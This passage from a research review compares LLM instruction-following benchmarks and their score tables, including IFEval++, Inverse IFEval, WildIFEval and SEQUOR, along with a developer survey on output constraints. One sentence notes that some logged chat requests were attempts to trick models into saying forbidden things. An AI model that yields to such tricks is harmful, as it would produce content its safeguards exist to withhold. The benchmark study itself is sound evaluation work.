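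ComplexIF's rankings are a milder case of this. The correlation between the two splits is 0.43 among the seven leading models and 0.90 among the other seven.

When models differ widely in size and general ability, those differences affect scores on almost every test and so determine most of the ranking. Among models of similar ability, the ranking depends more on particular strengths and on chance. Two tests can therefore rank a wide range of models similarly but disagree on the order of the best ones.

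*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compares the rankings of 23 models on several benchmarks with their style-controlled ranking on Arena, which is based on human votes. Surprisingly, IFEval matched the Arena ranking about as well as Arena-Hard, a benchmark built to predict those votes. The correlation was 0.919 for loose IFEval scores, 0.880 for strict IFEval scores and 0.905 for Arena-Hard.

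With only 23 models, a measured correlation of 0.919 could reflect a true value from about 0.8 to 0.97, so IFEval's small lead could be due to chance. Averaging each model's ranks on Arena-Hard and loose IFEval raised the correlation to 0.946, which suggests that each test measures something the other doesn't. The study also found lower correlations with Arena than test developers had reported, especially for AlpacaEval.

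The agreement between IFEval and human votes holds for models tuned for many purposes. It can fail when training targets one kind of test. Pyatkin and colleagues' training on program checks, for example, raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores. A high correlation between two tests is therefore weak evidence that they measure the same thing, and even weaker evidence that a change in training will move both scores in the same direction.

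Xu and colleagues also ran seven open models on IFBench. The models' ranking on the verifiable split had a correlation of 0.82 with prompt-level strict accuracy on IFBench, and 0.93 to 0.96 with the other three IFBench scores. This close agreement is unsurprising because both tests use the same types of constraint. The models that ranked differently on the two tests had IFBench scores within the margin of error of each other.

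Disagreement between tests was already visible in 2023, when Jiang and colleagues compared their FollowBench results with AlpacaEval win rates.

| Model (2023) | FollowBench, consistent levels | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.3 | 97.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.9 | 86.3 |
| WizardLM-13B | 2.2 | 89.2 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 2.2 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 2.1 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-7B | 1.9 | 71.4 |

WizardLM-13B beats GPT-3.5 on AlpacaEval but is well behind it on FollowBench. LLaMA2-Chat-70B shifts even more, ranking second on one test and fifth on the other. The correlation between the two tests across all six models is about 0.55, but six models are too few for a reliable estimate.

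Ignored constraints are only part of the explanation. These win rates were calculated before AlpacaEval corrected for length, so long answers may have inflated some of them. LLaMA2-Chat-70B's near-zero result on the pattern-copying items also lowered its FollowBench score.

### Ten versions of each IFEval prompt

A model can also do well on a benchmark and then fail on slightly different prompts. To measure this, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built IFEval++. They kept each of IFEval's 541 prompts, after correcting some flawed ones, and had a language model write nine variants:

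- three that reword the prompt without changing its meaning
- three that add an extra, compatible constraint, which doesn't count towards the score
- three that change a detail of the constraint, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", or move the same constraint to a different task

A second model, whose instructions included IFEval's scoring code, checked the variants for errors. In a trial, it caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately broken prompts.

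The main score, reliable@10, is the share of cases in which a model passes all ten versions. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, and every one scored lower on reliable@10 than on IFEval. The largest relative drop was 61.8%, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B. Much of that drop comes from requiring a model to pass ten prompts instead of one, though Zhou and Shbita cite the figure as the effect of rewording on IFEval scores.

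The third column shows each IFEval score raised to the tenth power, as an estimate of how strict the rule is. This is the expected reliable@10 score if a model had the same chance of passing every prompt and its results on the ten versions were independent. At the other extreme, a model that always passed or failed all ten versions together would score the same on reliable@10 as on IFEval.

| Model | IFEval | Expected if independent | Passed all ten |
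|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 66% | 78.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 18% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 61.6% | 1% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 0.4% | 22.2% |

All four models did much better than independence would predict, so passing one version makes passing the others more likely, but they were far from fully consistent. GPT-5's and Qwen3-0.6B's scores are both about two-fifths of the way from the third column to the second, so GPT-5's much smaller relative drop (18.3%) may come mainly from higher accuracy rather than greater consistency. This is only a rough measure, because some variants may be harder than the originals.

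Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval but seventh on reliable@10, which measures how often a model passes all ten versions. Another open model scored 87.6% on IFEval, three points higher than Gemma, but passed all ten versions in only 57.1% of cases.

Rewording alone lowered scores the least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 88.7% for the changed details and 86.5% for the added constraints. For Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 41.4%, 34.2% and 33.3%. GPT-5 did nearly as well on prompts with new wording, so memorising the exact text of the IFEval prompts can't explain most of its high score. But all the variants keep IFEval's 25 types of constraint, so they don't show how far the skill extends to new types, a question raised by the lower scores on IFBench.

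Some of the failures seem close to random. In a pilot study with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues varied the length limits in 48 prompts in steps of ten words. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made the model fail on many prompts, even though any answer within the first limit is also within the second. The new number must have led the model to write a different answer, which happened to be too long.

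Generating several answers and rejecting the bad ones helped most. With this method, Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the most reliable of the open models. The small model could evidently write compliant answers to many of the prompts it had failed, but didn't do so every time.

### Instructions that go against training

IFEval++ changes prompts without making them strange. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models can produce things that example answers in tuning data rarely contain. Its eight types of instruction reverse common habits in this data, such as correct answers, tidy formatting and well-commented code. The test has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, and judge models score the answers.

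Zhang and colleagues compare the instructions to IQ test puzzles, which people rarely meet in daily life but which may still measure a general ability. They don't claim that the instructions are useful in themselves.

The table shows English scores overall and for three of the eight types. The "faulty questions" contain a mistake that the model should notice.

| Model | Overall | Code without comments | Deliberately wrong answers | Faulty questions |
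|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.7 | 82.9 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, reasoning | 67.2 | 80.1 | 90.3 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.6 | 85.0 | 32.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 54.2 | 79.7 | 58.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 82.9 | 30.8 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 40.3 | 85.4 | 21.9 | 34.8 |

Model rankings on Inverse IFEval differ a good deal from those on IFEval. Qwen3-235B Instruct was fifth on IFEval but 13th on Inverse IFEval according to the paper's chart, or 15th according to its text. Doubao-Seed-1.6, a reasoning model from ByteDance, rose from 12th to sixth. Models that reason before answering generally gained places and those that don't generally lost them, although GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, fell from fourth to ninth.

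However, the scores by type seem to measure different things rather than one general ability to resist habits. All six models in the table leave out code comments about equally well, but their scores for deliberately wrong answers range from 22 to 90. Training a model to be truthful may make it reluctant to give false answers even on request, and some developers may want that reluctance. Noticing a mistake in a question is another skill, and it depends partly on knowledge.

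Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, studied a narrower version of the problem. They gave models three familiar tasks and asked for something other than the usual answer: a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite of a text's sentiment, or twice the result of a maths problem. Each instruction came in three wordings. To avoid counting questions that a model couldn't answer anyway, they looked only at those it got right under normal instructions:

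Failure rate = P(gives the correct answer when told not to | gives the correct answer when asked for it)

Five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 were tested with reasoning switched off. The table gives results for one dataset of each kind, averaged over the three wordings.

| Model size (parameters) | Reading questions, normal accuracy | Reading questions, failure rate | Film reviews, failure rate | Arithmetic, failure rate |
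|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2% | 95.7% | 93.6% | 60.7% |
| 2 billion | 81.1% | 98.0% | 84.1% | 21.5% |
| 4 billion | 90.6% | 80.7% | 36.8% | 19.9% |
| 9 billion | 92.8% | 25.1% | 49.9% | 5.2% |
| 27 billion | 95.0% | 4.2% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The two smallest models could answer most of the reading questions but failed to follow nearly every instruction to choose a wrong option. The 27-billion-parameter model almost always followed it. Random choice would fail 25% of the time on the reading questions, because three of the four options are wrong, and 50% of the time on the film reviews. The nine-billion-parameter model did no better than random choice, although its high accuracy under normal instructions makes it unlikely that it was guessing.

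The arithmetic figures are harder to interpret. A model that returns neither the right answer nor its double hasn't followed the instruction, but the failure rate doesn't count that response as a failure. The two smallest models also solved fewer than one in ten of these problems under normal instructions, so their rates depend on very few cases.

Wording mattered most for the mid-sized models. On a set of 197 sentences from financial news, the nine-billion-parameter model had an average failure rate of 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings. It must have failed nearly every time with at least one wording and mostly followed the instruction with another. A test with only one wording could have ranked this model near the top or the bottom.

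Size helps less on Inverse IFEval. Qwen3-235B Instruct scored only 21.9 there for deliberately wrong answers, although it has nearly nine times as many parameters as the largest Qwen3.5 model in this study. The answer format may explain some of the difference. Farajidizaji and Raina accepted only the four option letters or the two sentiment labels, so the model could not refuse or add a correction, as it could in an open-ended answer.

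### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

Even ordinary instructions can cause trouble. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 tuned models the multiple-choice questions from MMLU and told them to reply with only the label of the correct option. They tested the same options with the labels A to D, 1 to 4, and I to IV. An answer counted only if it matched the correct label exactly.

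On average, the models scored 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. One 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 80.6% with numbers and 8.4% with Roman numerals. It could answer many of the questions that it got wrong when Roman numerals were required.

Lim and Lim separated instruction following from knowledge by counting how often models replied with a permitted label, whether or not the answer was correct. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the share was 98.8% when the labels were numbers, 51.2% when they were letters and 44.1% when they were Roman numerals. Many models replied with a number when told to use a letter. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the share to 58.2% for letters and 56.1% for Roman numerals, but neither increase was statistically significant.

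Without the instruction, average MMLU accuracy in the 17 models tested fell by about 11 points with Roman numerals and two points with numbers. The instruction thus helped most with the least familiar labels, though not enough to close the gap.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly the models would do in normal use. Lim and Lim compressed all the models to four bits per parameter to save memory, which can reduce quality, and tested the largest ones on only 5% of the questions. Exact matching also fails a reply such as "B. Kidney", which breaks the instruction but would satisfy most users. In another test, the options had labels but no text, and models often failed to choose a label. A reply pointing out the missing text would count as a failure, although it might be the most helpful one.

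Replying with one of four given labels is about as simple as a constraint can be. Many of these models could do it when the labels were numbers but not when they were letters. Passing in one format is therefore poor evidence that a model can follow the same instruction in another.

### Size, reasoning and tuning

Finished models differ in more than their tuning, so none of these rankings can isolate its effect. Whether a model reasons before answering can outweigh the other differences. In ComplexIF's main ranking, the Claude and Gemini models used reasoning, while all but one of the open models had it switched off. When Xu and colleagues switched it on for Qwen3.5 27B, its score on the verifiable split rose from 22.3% to 37.6%. With no further tuning, that would have moved it from ninth place to second, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

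Model size can have just as large an effect. Farajidizaji and Raina tested five Qwen3.5 models that, they say, share a design and a tuning recipe and differ mainly in number of parameters. One model nearly always ignored an instruction to answer wrongly, and another nearly always followed it.

Zhang and colleagues attribute low scores on Inverse IFEval to habits learned in tuning, citing the poor results of models such as Qwen3-235B Instruct. But Qwen3-235B Thinking was also tuned, and it scored 14 points higher in English. A base model might do worse than either. To show that tuning creates the habits, researchers would need to test one, which would again raise the problem of how to prompt it.

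Lim and Lim compared five base models with their tuned versions on MMLU-Pro, with and without worked examples. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between the best and worst label formats in only five. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without examples, tuning added one point with number labels, 14 with letters and 30 with Roman numerals, so almost all the gain was in using the required labels. For Llama 8B, it added eight points with numbers and only two with Roman numerals, which widened the gap.

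## What users and developers ask for: chat logs and a survey

Someone who asks a chatbot for one letter would hardly mind getting "B. Kidney" instead of "B", but a program that expects a single letter may stop working. How much a test result matters therefore depends on whose requests the test resembles. Evidence about real requests comes mainly from the logs of public chatbots and a survey of people who build software with language models.

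### Constraints in chat logs

In *WildIFEval*, Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) looked for constraints in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations from Chatbot Arena and a related demo. They took the first message of each conversation and left out any that were toxic, about code or not in English. A language model then estimated how likely each remaining message was to contain constraints, and they kept the top 10%. Another model split each of these requests into separate constraints.

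This produced 11,813 requests with an average of 3.25 constraints each. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) reports an average of 3.5 for a smaller set of real requests. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that 56.4% of IFEval's prompts have one constraint, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three, which averages to about 1.5. Some of the gap between WildIFEval and IFEval probably comes from WildIFEval's filter, because requests with several constraints are easier to recognise than those with one.

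In a typical request, a user asks for a poem about a puppy that is nervous about being adopted. The poem must have 16 lines, mention the puppy's black spots and include at least two lines of dialogue from the new family. Lior and colleagues had a model sort all the constraints into eight types. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of whether code could check each type.

| Type | Example | Could code check it? |
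|---|---|---|
| Include or avoid | mention the puppy's black spots | sometimes |
| Focus or emphasis | consider that a leader's lack of confidence may come from character, not education | rarely |
| Format and structure | list each restaurant's name and description in a set layout | usually |
| Length | at most 150 words | usually |
| Editing | change 75% of the words | sometimes |
| Style and tone | be professional and encouraging | no |
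| Persona and role | act as a yoga coach | no |
| Quality | make sure the answer is not biased | no |

The most common constraints are on what to include or avoid and on what to emphasise, though the method may exaggerate their lead. The filter's prompt lists phrases that signal a constraint, such as "avoid mentioning" and "write as if you were", but none concerns length. Lior and colleagues also acknowledge that content constraints are hard to distinguish from the task itself. For example, in a request about which bodybuilding division each *Baywatch* lifeguard would enter, working out the divisions counts as a constraint.

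A judge model checked each constraint, and a model's score is the share of constraints it met in each request, averaged across requests. The best of the 14 models scored 0.65. All of them did worse on requests with more constraints, and much worse on length than on other types of constraint. The low scores on length may be partly due to judging errors, because the judge had to estimate word counts without a program. People checked its verdicts on 20 answers and agreed with 15, but the sample is too small to show much about its accuracy. A later version of the paper uses a different judge, DeepSeek-V3.

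WildIFEval's ranking of models has a Kendall correlation of 0.9 with IFEval's, which means the two tests put about 95% of pairs of models in the same order. IFEval's unnatural prompts thus seem to rank models much as real requests do. But WildIFEval's ranking has an even higher correlation, 0.96, with that of MMLU, which tests knowledge. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, so general ability probably determined most of the order. Of the eight types, length produced the ranking that agreed least with the others.

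### The same logs, stretched to 50 turns

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, used the same collection to build a test of long conversations. They extracted constraints from whole conversations, not just first messages, and had three judge models filter them. A constraint had to suit at least 70% of 100 sample tasks. Models also had to break it most of the time when not asked to follow it, which ruled out "Answer in proper English." The judges had to agree at least 70% of the time on whether answers met it. This left 1,446 constraints, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "All responses must be snarky".

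The researchers excluded content constraints from the start because they are hard to extract and rarely carry over from one topic to another. SEQUOR's constraints are real, but they therefore leave out the kinds most common in WildIFEval. The questions are synthetic; a model wrote 50 for each of 200 invented people.

When models received one constraint at the start, their accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the 50th. It fell by 38% with three constraints at the start, and by 63% when constraints were added one at a time. Even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a 40% drop in accuracy in that last case.

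Replacing the old constraint with a new one brought accuracy back to about its first-turn level, so the length of the conversation can't be the whole problem. Distance from the instruction seems to matter more. ComplexIF's shorter conversations showed no such effect, perhaps because the tested model had not written the earlier replies. In SEQUOR the model writes them itself, so after one lapse it may keep copying its own mistake.

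SEQUOR gives its judge only the constraint and the current answer, so judging doesn't get harder as the conversation gets longer. In a trial, however, the judge wrongly failed 11.5% of the answers written to satisfy a constraint. The scores are therefore probably too low, especially where an answer has to meet three constraints.

### What developers wanted

*We Need Structured Output* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 51 people at a large technology company in the autumn of 2023. All used an internal tool for trying out prompts, and 59% were software engineers. The survey asked each person for three real uses in which constraints on a model's output were necessary or helpful. It collected 134 uses, some of which the researchers placed in more than one category. The last column is again a rough estimate.

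| Constraint | Share of uses | Precision wanted | Could code check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A set format or template | 26.1% | exact | yes |
| One of a fixed list of options | 23.9% | exact | yes |
| Valid JSON, often with named fields | 16.4% | exact | yes |
| Length | 16.4% | approximate | yes |
| Leaving out certain terms, items or actions | 8.2% | exact | sometimes |
| Staying truthful and grounded | 8.2% | exact | no |
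| Style, tone or persona | 6.7% | approximate | no |
| A particular code grammar or dialect | 4.5% | exact | usually |
| No unrequested changes or advice | 4.5% | exact | rarely |
| Including certain terms or content | 2.2% | exact | sometimes |
| Staying on a topic | 2.2% | exact | no |

One reason was to save development time. Respondents described writing "ad-hoc plumbing code" to repair badly formed answers, or requesting several answers until one was valid. One estimated that guaranteed formats could save "dozens of hours of work per week". The model was often part of a larger system, so other software had to read its output. Some respondents had to fit text into a space on a screen and discarded answers that were too long. Others wanted the format to stay the same when they switched to a cheaper model. Other reasons included keeping personal information out of answers and making users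 trust the product.

Several respondents wanted only the answer, with no explanation. For example, extra text after "Positive" can break a program that needs just the verdict on a film review. Liu and colleagues suggest that training models to be conversational and detailed makes them less suited to such uses. In a possible example from the checklist study, training with Skywork raised AlpacaEval scores but lowered strict IFEval accuracy. The strict score is the relevant one for output that a program reads, because the program won't remove a friendly first line unless someone has written code to do so.

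### How much a program could check

The 134 uses received 160 category labels. Formats, fixed options, JSON and length account for 111 of these, or 69%. Adding code grammar and all the constraints on including or leaving out particular content raises the share to 82%. A program could therefore check roughly 70% to 80% of what these developers wanted, but only its form. For example, it could confirm that a sentiment label is on the permitted list, but not that the label is right for the review.

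Code can check a much smaller share of the constraints in chat requests. The first seven sample requests in the *WildIFEval* paper's appendix contain 20 constraints, of which code could check about seven to nine. Only about four resemble any of IFEval's 25 types. The other checkable ones would need code written for that one request, such as code that compares the response with the original text to see whether 75% of the words have changed. Seven examples chosen to show variety are weak evidence, but the share is even lower in a larger source. In ComplexIF's rubric split, which Xu and colleagues modelled on AdvancedIF's human-written prompts, a program checks 2,044 of the 10,003 items, or 20%. More code might be able to check some of the rest.

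Code could probably check between a fifth and a half of the constraints in chat requests, and the rest would need a judge. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* goes further and calls rule-based evaluation of real requests infeasible.

### Matching tests to uses

Program-checked tests resemble developers' requests more closely than chat users' requests, but the resemblance is loose. IFEval's JSON constraint accepts any valid JSON, while the survey respondents wanted particular fields. Three of IFEval's constraint types concern capital letters in English, and *IndicIFEval* (2026), an adaptation for 14 Indian languages, puts them in a separate group. None of the examples that Liu and colleagues quote are like these three.

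Pyatkin and colleagues introduce IFBench with two examples of constraints that users add: answering only with yes or no, and using the word "abracadabra" at least three times. The survey gives good evidence that people ask for the first kind, since nearly a quarter of the uses involved choosing from a fixed list. IFBench has a similar constraint, which requires one of four options and no explanation. Lim and Lim's test of option labels is even closer to these uses. A developer who needs a classifier would learn more from that test than from a score averaged over constraints such as palindromes and words of prime length.

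Rubric tests such as InFoBench and AdvancedIF are the better guide for chat users because they can cover content, tone and audience. Preference tests are most relevant to requests with no explicit constraints. The WildIFEval filter was designed to remove such requests, and neither the logs nor the survey gives their share of all requests.

Instructions for agents are more demanding. *SEIF* (2026) describes AgentIF, a benchmark with 707 instructions from 50 real applications in which models use tools. The instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, including conditions, formats and safety requirements.

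### Where exact compliance matters

Exactness matters most when a small error makes the whole answer useless. A missing bracket in JSON can stop a program, and a YouTube Shorts title can't exceed 100 characters. But most respondents wanted only approximate length limits. If the limit is 100 words, IFEval fails an answer of 101 words just as it fails one of 300. Such strictness suits the YouTube title but is too harsh for an email summary. Exactness matters least for style and for vague requests, such as keeping sentences "as short as possible".

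A constraint that takes judgement to check can still require exact compliance. Respondents wanted models to leave out personal information every time, and code can't reliably recognise all of it. A judge that is right 90% of the time would be a poor safeguard for personal information, even if it were good enough to rank models on tone.

Developers now rely less on the model to follow format instructions than they did when Liu and colleagues ran the survey. With constrained decoding, software blocks any token that would break the required format as the model writes. *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (2024) describes this technique as widely available from commercial vendors. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) cites launches of structured output in OpenAI's API in August 2024 and on Claude's developer platform in December 2025. Developers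 with access to such a feature have less reason to choose a model for its JSON score, but they still need the model to put the right values in the fields.

### Constraints that nobody wrote down

WildIFEval and SEQUOR both draw on conversations from April to August 2023, so they are not independent evidence about users. These users had chosen to try a public demo, and some were testing the models. Lior and colleagues noticed that some requests with many constraints were attempts to trick a model into saying something forbidden. Office workers using a paid assistant in 2026 may ask for quite different things.

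The survey has a similar problem because its respondents were 51 volunteers from one company. It also counts each kind of use once, however often it runs, so a classifier that labels a million reviews a day counts the same as a prompt that someone tried on a single afternoon.

People may also leave out constraints they expect a model to ignore. Someone who has seen a chatbot miss several word limits may stop setting them and shorten the text by hand, and the logs would then make length seem less important than it is. The survey avoids some of this problem because respondents reported what they needed rather than what they had typed. This may be one reason exact formats feature so heavily in it. Comparing the constraints the same users write before and after a model gets better at following them would show how much demand the logs miss.
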